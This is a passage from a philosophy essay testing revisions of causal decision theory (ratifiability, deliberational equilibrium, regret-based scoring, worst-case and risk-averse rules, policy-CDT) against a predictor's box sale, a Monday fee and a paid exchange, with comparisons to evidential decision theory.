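| | Buy B1 | Buy B2 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of buying B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Sure of buying B2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Sure of declining | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

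For the exchange, suppose the agent has asked for box A and the assistant has offered her B for $60:

| | Keep A | Pay $60 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of keeping A | $0 | $10 |
| Sure of paying | −$70 | −$60 |

The verdict on the 20-cent fee depends on what she expects to do on Tuesday. She pays if she expects to buy a box and thinks the seller has probably foreseen which one, but not if she expects to decline.

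### Ratifiable options only

The oldest revision allows an agent to choose only a ratifiable option, one that CDT still ranks best once she is sure of choosing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey introduced this requirement into EDT so that EDT would recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Weirich and William Harper later combined it with the CDT formula. Schwarz says that adding the requirement was a popular response in the early 1980s to cases in which a choice gives the agent information she should have used in making it.

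In the sale, no option is best in its own row of the table. The requirement therefore rightly rules out both boxes, but it also rules out declining. It doesn't prevent the sure loss either, because if she expects to buy a box on Tuesday, paying the 20 cents is ratifiable and refusing isn't. In the exchange, paying is better in both rows, so she has to pay the $60.

A defender of the requirement can say that a rational agent can always toss a coin, and that tossing one is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with a case in which the seller leaves both boxes empty if he predicts a toss. A buyer who is sure she will toss would then rather keep her dollar, so again no option is ratifiable. She could avoid this only if the seller couldn't predict even whether she would randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer think someone who insists on such unpredictability might as well say that cases like Newcomb's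 problem are impossible or irrelevant. Harper is willing to say that no option is permissible in decisions like the one among the three boxes. That is consistent, but it's odd for a theory of rational choice to have no answer to whether the buyer should spend a dollar.

Requiring a choice to be ratifiable can also pick out a poor option. *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* discusses Brian Skyrms's case of three shells and a perfect predictor. There is always $1 under shell F. If the predictor forecast F, there is nothing under G and H. If he forecast G, there is $9 under G and $10 under H. If he forecast H, there is $10 under G and $9 under H. Only F is ratifiable, because someone sure of taking G would rather have H, and someone sure of taking H would rather have G. Someone who follows the requirement therefore gets $1, while someone who takes G or H gets $9.

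### Where deliberation comes to rest

Skyrms, Arntzenius and James Joyce ask where the agent's deliberation would settle, rather than requiring a ratifiable option. As she deliberates, her inclinations and beliefs affect each other, which Huttegger (2023) calls a feedback loop in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Joyce thinks she should keep deliberating until she has nothing more to learn, because a fully rational decision uses all the available information. Huttegger grants that deliberation always takes time and effort for real people, but thinks we can ignore this when comparing the best versions of rival theories.

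None of this leads the buyer to decline. Suppose she starts out equally inclined to all three options. Each box is then worth $1 to her and declining is worth nothing, so she leans towards the boxes. Her deliberation can settle only when she is evenly split between the boxes, each of which is then worth about 69 cents to her. The better box is always worth at least 50 cents to her, so declining can never tie with it, and her inclination to decline shrinks to zero, even though declining was the only option sure to save her money.

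The buyer still has to pick one box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that an agent may regret the act that results from such deliberation. Arntzenius thinks the regret counts against the act's rationality, and Joyce denies this. So Joyce can say that the buyer does nothing wrong in buying B1, although she will prefer B2 as soon as she has picked B1. Arntzenius seems to count only her evenly split state of mind as rational, which doesn't tell her which box to buy.

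Whether the purchase costs her money depends on how predictably she breaks the tie. If the seller has to guess, she profits on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday. If he can usually foresee her choice, she pays the 20 cents. She also pays the $60 if the predictor could foresee how she would pick her first box, and otherwise keeps what she has.

Schwarz's best-equilibrium CDT gives more definite advice when there are several equilibria, because it requires the agent to end up in the best one. With the three shells, being certain of taking F is an equilibrium worth $1. Being evenly split between G and H is worth $9.50, provided the predictor can't foresee which one the agent will take, so the theory requires her to be evenly split.

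Schwarz also judges a state of indecision by its probable outcome for the buyer, so he finds no equilibrium in the sale when the seller can foresee how her indecision will end. Being undecided is then worth −25 cents, while each box taken separately still looks worth 69 cents, so she has a reason to stop being undecided and then a reason to become undecided again. When the seller has to guess, the buyer should stay undecided between the boxes.

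In an exchange with Gallow, Schwarz explains how a customer who is told to stay undecided might still end up buying a box. On his view, choosing an act means forming an intention to do it, and an agent can perform an act without having chosen it. The customer can't rationally intend to buy B1, but some process in her brain may eventually make her reach for it. Gallow suggested that an act could then be permissible to perform, though not to choose, if it has a positive probability in the best equilibrium. By that standard, when the seller has to guess, the customer may take either box but may not keep her dollar. This is a good result for her because she makes a profit on average, but she still needs help with the other seller.

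### Comparing regrets

In the equilibrium theories, the values of an agent's acts depend on how likely she thinks she is to do each one. Gallow finds the resulting instability disturbing because it is so predictable. Under CDT, the man should go to Aleppo, but his going there then gives him a reason to reconsider, even though he could have worked out beforehand what he would learn by going.

Gallow thinks EDT is right to take account of what an act would tell the agent, but that it counts too much. News about how good the world already is should make no difference. News about how much better or worse her act makes things, compared with the alternative, should. Write U(B | A) for the CDT value of B to someone who is sure of choosing A. In a choice between A and B:

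Score of A = U(A | A) − U(B | A)

Score of B = U(B | B) − U(A | B)

She should choose the option with the higher score. If both scores are negative, she'll wish she had chosen the other option whatever she does, but she'll regret the higher-scoring option less. The scores don't depend on how likely she thinks she is to choose either option.

David Barnett independently defends the same rule for pairs and calls the score a degree of ratifiability. Pruss (2025) reached an equivalent rule in a blog post before learning that Barnett had published it. In Pruss's example, box A holds $60 if the forecast was B and $10 otherwise, and box B holds $50 if the forecast was A and nothing otherwise. Neither box is ratifiable. With a perfect predictor, A scores 10 − 50 = −40 and B scores 0 − 60 = −60, so the agent takes A. This seems right, because the boxes would be on a par if A held $50 when the forecast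 was B and nothing otherwise, and A holds $10 more than that whatever the forecast was.

The rule also does well in Spencer and Wells's Frustrater, where the agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If the predictor is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are evenly split, either box scores −25 against the envelope, while the envelope scores −10 against either box, so the agent takes the envelope.

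But the same calculation makes her buy a box from the seller. In the first table, buying B1 scores −$0.25 against declining, and declining scores −$1.63 against buying B1. The two boxes tie with each other, so under this rule she buys one of them and loses 25 cents on average. This result doesn't depend on the assumption about how the seller's mistakes are distributed, because declining can't score better than −$1.25 under any distribution. Someone who takes the envelope thinks she has passed up a box worth slightly more, whereas someone who keeps her dollar thinks she has passed up a box that almost certainly holds $3. The rule favors the option with the smaller regret, and the seller has set his prices so that this option is buying a box.

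She also pays the 20 cents on Monday because she expects to buy on Tuesday. In the exchange, paying scores $10 and keeping A scores −$10, so she pays the $60 as well, a result Gallow accepts. An agent who follows this rule, which was meant to fix the instability of CDT, therefore loses money in all three cases.

Barnett and Gallow disagree about cases with more than two options. Suppose there are three boxes, P, Q and R, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. If he predicted P, he put $50 in R. If he predicted Q, he put $150 in P, and if he predicted R, he put $100 in Q. The other boxes are empty each time. In pairwise comparisons of the scores, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Barnett accepts that the agent's preferences are then cyclic. Gallow has her list the comparisons from the largest margin to the smallest and strike out any that would complete a cycle with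 those above it. This removes her preference for R over P, so she takes P. Gallow borrowed the procedure from Nicolaus Tideman's method of counting votes.

Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* belongs to the same family. It includes Minimal CDT, so it also requires her to pay in the exchange. In the sale, any tournament in which the higher score wins each match gives the same result as Gallow's rule, because each box beats declining.

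Spencer has objected to the scoring rule on other grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that the rule sometimes forbids an option the agent is going to take, even though taking it is evidence that it has better prospects than any alternative.

### Preparing for the worst

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different repair that does let the buyer keep her dollar. They say it may be unrealistic to expect her to have a single probability for each forecast. She might instead consider several probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it.

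Suppose she considers the three sets of beliefs in the first table. Each box is worth −25 cents at worst, and declining is worth zero under all three, so she declines. If she foresees this on Monday, she doesn't pay the 20 cents either. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the version with L and M, M is worth $10 more than L on every distribution, so its worst value is also $10 higher.

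The two boxes are roughly complementary bets, because whenever one is empty the other is full. An agent with a single distribution must find at least one of them worth its price, and the seller relies on this. The philosopher Seamus Bradley has argued that an agent with several distributions needn't accept either of two complementary bets, and that refusing both can protect her from more ordinary Dutch books.

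If she has a coin that the seller can't predict, the worst-case rule also gives her a reason to choose a box by tossing it, which ordinary CDT never does. Each box is worth −25 cents at worst, but a random choice between them is worth about 69 cents at worst. By the same reasoning, the man in Damascus buys the merchant's coin toss if the fee is small.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't apply the rule to the exchange, but it does badly there. B is still worth $70 more than A under every distribution she has reason to consider. In the second table, keeping A is worth −$70 at worst and paying is worth −$60, so she pays.

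Her protection in the sale also lasts only as long as she is uncertain about the probabilities. Suppose the seller publishes records showing that he forecasts B1 for half his customers and B2 for the rest. If she adopts those figures as her only probabilities, she expects to gain 50 cents from either box and buys one. She may also be too cautious with honest sellers. Suppose a shopkeeper who makes no forecasts has put $3 in one of the boxes, and her probabilities that it is in B1 range from 10% to 90%. At worst, she expects to lose 70 cents on either box. Without a coin to flip, she buys neither, though either might well have been a bargain.

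### Aversion to risk

An agent can keep one distribution, rather than using several, and give less weight to the better outcomes. Solomon proposes this for the Frustrater and suspects that people who prefer the envelope simply like its safety.

The proposal uses a formula by Lara Buchak. List the possible outcomes of an act from worst to best. Then:

Value = worst outcome + Σ (gain from each outcome to the next) × r(probability of doing at least that well)

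If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is averse to risk, because a 50% chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of the gain. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor forecast the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Each box then has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100. Its value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25, so she prefers the $40.

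Solomon doesn't claim that risk aversion of this kind is rational. A causalist who thinks it is can use the formula and take the envelope. One who thinks it isn't can say that the envelope appeals to people for a bad reason, as she would say of other risk-averse choices that expected utility can't accommodate.

The envelope isn't ratifiable even for a risk-averse agent. With a 90% reliable predictor, an agent sure of taking it would value each box at about $45. In Solomon's model, the agent's deliberation settles at an inclination of about 85% to take the envelope and about 7% to take each box.

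The formula is much less help against the seller, whom Solomon doesn't discuss. With r(p) = p², buying a box is worth −1 + 3p² dollars to her, where p is her probability that it is full, so she buys only if p is above about 58%. If she thinks each box has an even chance of being full, she declines. But the more she leans towards declining, the more likely she thinks each box is to be full. All three options tie when she is only about 5% inclined to decline and about 48% inclined to buy each box. The seller can remove that 5% by raising the prize to $3.90. She then ends up evenly split between the boxes, and he still makes 2.5 cents a sale on average.

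On Monday, her caution makes things worse. If she expects to buy a box on Tuesday, she gives it a 25% chance of being full, so the purchase is worth −1 + 3 × 0.25² dollars, or about −81 cents. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 25 cents to cancel the sale, but she would pay up to 81. She also pays the $60 for the exchange, because its value under the formula is higher than that of keeping A, whichever option she is inclined to choose.

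Solomon argues that risk-averse CDT also handles Two Rooms, in which the agent chooses between a sure $35 in Room 1 and facing the Frustrater in Room 2. If she knows that she'll take the envelope, Room 2 is worth $40 and she goes in. But this doesn't fit well with the model of deliberation. Suppose she ends her deliberation 85% inclined to take the envelope. If her inclinations are a fair forecast of what she'll do, she has about a 15% chance of taking a box instead, and the box will probably be empty. Buchak's formula then values Room 2 at about $30, so she takes the $35, as a risk-neutral follower of CDT does.

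### Choosing whole plans

The buyer pays on Monday because she disagrees with the choice she'll make on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider removing the disagreement by having her act on Tuesday as she would have committed herself to act on Monday, even though she couldn't make that commitment. They call this policy-CDT. Her four policies are to pay the fee, or to refuse it and then buy B1, buy B2 or buy nothing. Refusing the fee and buying nothing leaves her 20 cents better off than paying the fee, whatever the forecast was, so she doesn't pay, and the sure loss disappears.

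She still has to follow one of the other policies. The seller has already made his forecast on Monday, so the CDT formula values at least one of the policies that end with buying a box at 50 cents or more. If she chooses by that value, she buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, where she used to lose 20 cents for certain. Her choices are now consistent, but she is 5 cents worse off on average. When the seller offers the boxes without any Monday fee, she has only one choice to make, so her policies are just her acts and policy-CDT recommends the same act as CDT.

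Planning does save her the $60. Every plan that includes an exchange costs $60 more than asking for the same box at the start, so she rejects those plans. To carry out one of the remaining plans, she has to turn down the assistant's offer by sticking to the plan because it was the best one when she adopted it. McClennen advised this and called it *resolute choice*.

A resolute agent violates a principle that McClennen called *separability*, which says that what she should do now depends only on what lies ahead of her, not on which decisions she faced earlier. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how strange the violations can be. On Thursday, someone decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday she could still have influenced the prediction, so CDT would have told her to commit to taking one box. If policy-CDT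 tells her to follow the policy she would have committed to before her first decision, she takes one box on Saturday. If she had never faced the peppermint decision, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

Being offered a peppermint also changes her choice in the box sale. Suppose that on Saturday, before the seller makes his forecast, she decides whether to eat one. Committing then to buy a box would probably have led him to leave it empty, while committing to buy nothing would have cost her nothing. So on Tuesday she buys no box if she was offered a peppermint, and buys one if she wasn't. One could avoid this by always going back to a time before the forecast, even if she had nothing to decide then. But she would take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem in which she could once have influenced the forecast, and few causalists would want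 that.

Policy-CDT faces a different problem when the buyer's spouse makes Monday's decision. The buyer then chooses only on Tuesday, so a policy for her alone leads her to buy a box, and the spouse still pays the 20 cents. To prevent this, policy-CDT would have to treat the couple's choices as parts of one policy, and Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear to them how the theory should handle the case. It's hard to see why the couple should lose 20 cents when they divide the decisions but keep the money when one of them makes both.

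Rothfus's plan-based CDT also aims to treat present and future acts alike. Solomon suggests that it may keep the agent out of Room 1. The plan of entering Room 2 and taking the envelope pays $5 more than Room 1 in every state. But if she compares plans by the CDT formula, entering Room 2 and taking box A is better still, since it is worth $50 on the beliefs in Spencer's example. She then enters Room 2, takes a box and averages $26, when Room 1 would have given her $35. As with the fee, she was right to expect that she would choose badly, and the plan only stops her from guarding against it.

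### Giving up causal dominance

The table compares the revisions with EDT. Many of the verdicts come from the calculations above, not from statements by the revisions' defenders. "Predictable" means that the seller or predictor can foresee even how the agent breaks ties.

| Rule | Box sale | 20-cent fee | $60 exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifiable options only | No advice | Pays if she expects to buy | Pays |
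| Deliberation to equilibrium | Buys | Pays if predictable | Pays if predictable |
| Best-equilibrium CDT | Stays undecided; no equilibrium if predictable | Refuses, unless she is predictable and expects to buy | Pays if predictable |
| Gallow and Barnett | Buys | Pays | Pays |
| Worst case | Declines | Refuses | Pays |
| Risk-averse CDT, r(p) = p² | Usually buys | Pays | Pays |
| Whole plans | Buys | Refuses, then buys a box | Refuses |
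| EDT | Declines | Refuses | Refuses |

Causal dominance doesn't require anyone to buy in the box sale. Each box does worse than declining in one column of the payoffs, so a causalist can keep the principle and still refuse, as the worst-case rule shows. But in the exchange, paying causally dominates keeping the first box when the predictor is perfect. Any theory that applies causal dominance to that choice on its own therefore requires the agent to pay. She can keep the $60 only if she violates the principle or is bound by an earlier plan.

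A theory can break the principle and still recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gallow discusses another of Spencer and Wells's cases, the Semi-Frustrater, in which the agent points to a white or a black box and gets what it holds. The predictor put $100 in the box he thought she wouldn't point to. His prediction is certain to be right if she points with her left hand, but only 50% likely to be right if she points with her right, for which she also pays a small fee, say $1. Pointing to a given box with her left hand pays $1 more than pointing to it with her right, whichever box holds the money, so the left hand causally dominates. Yet she gets nothing if she uses her left hand and an average of $49 if she uses her right.

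Gallow's rule selects the right hand. Pointing to black with the right hand beats pointing to white with the left by 98, and the same is true with the colours reversed. Pointing with the left hand beats pointing to the same box with the right by only 2. These preferences form a circle, so the rule overrides the weaker ones, which it does only in unusual cases. The exchange has only two options and no circle, so the rule selects the dominant option and she pays.

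The remaining possibility is a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. EDT is the obvious candidate, though it has drawbacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention other theories by David Gauthier, by Wolfgang Spohn, and by Levinstein and Soares. As they understand these theories, none recommends buying a box from the seller.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gallow's argument that any decision theory that removes instability must also reject the sure-thing principle, a principle of dominance. It also reports Rhys Borchert and Spencer's argument that solutions to instability are difficult to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, causalists who want a stable theory may also have to reconsider their answer to Newcomb's problem.
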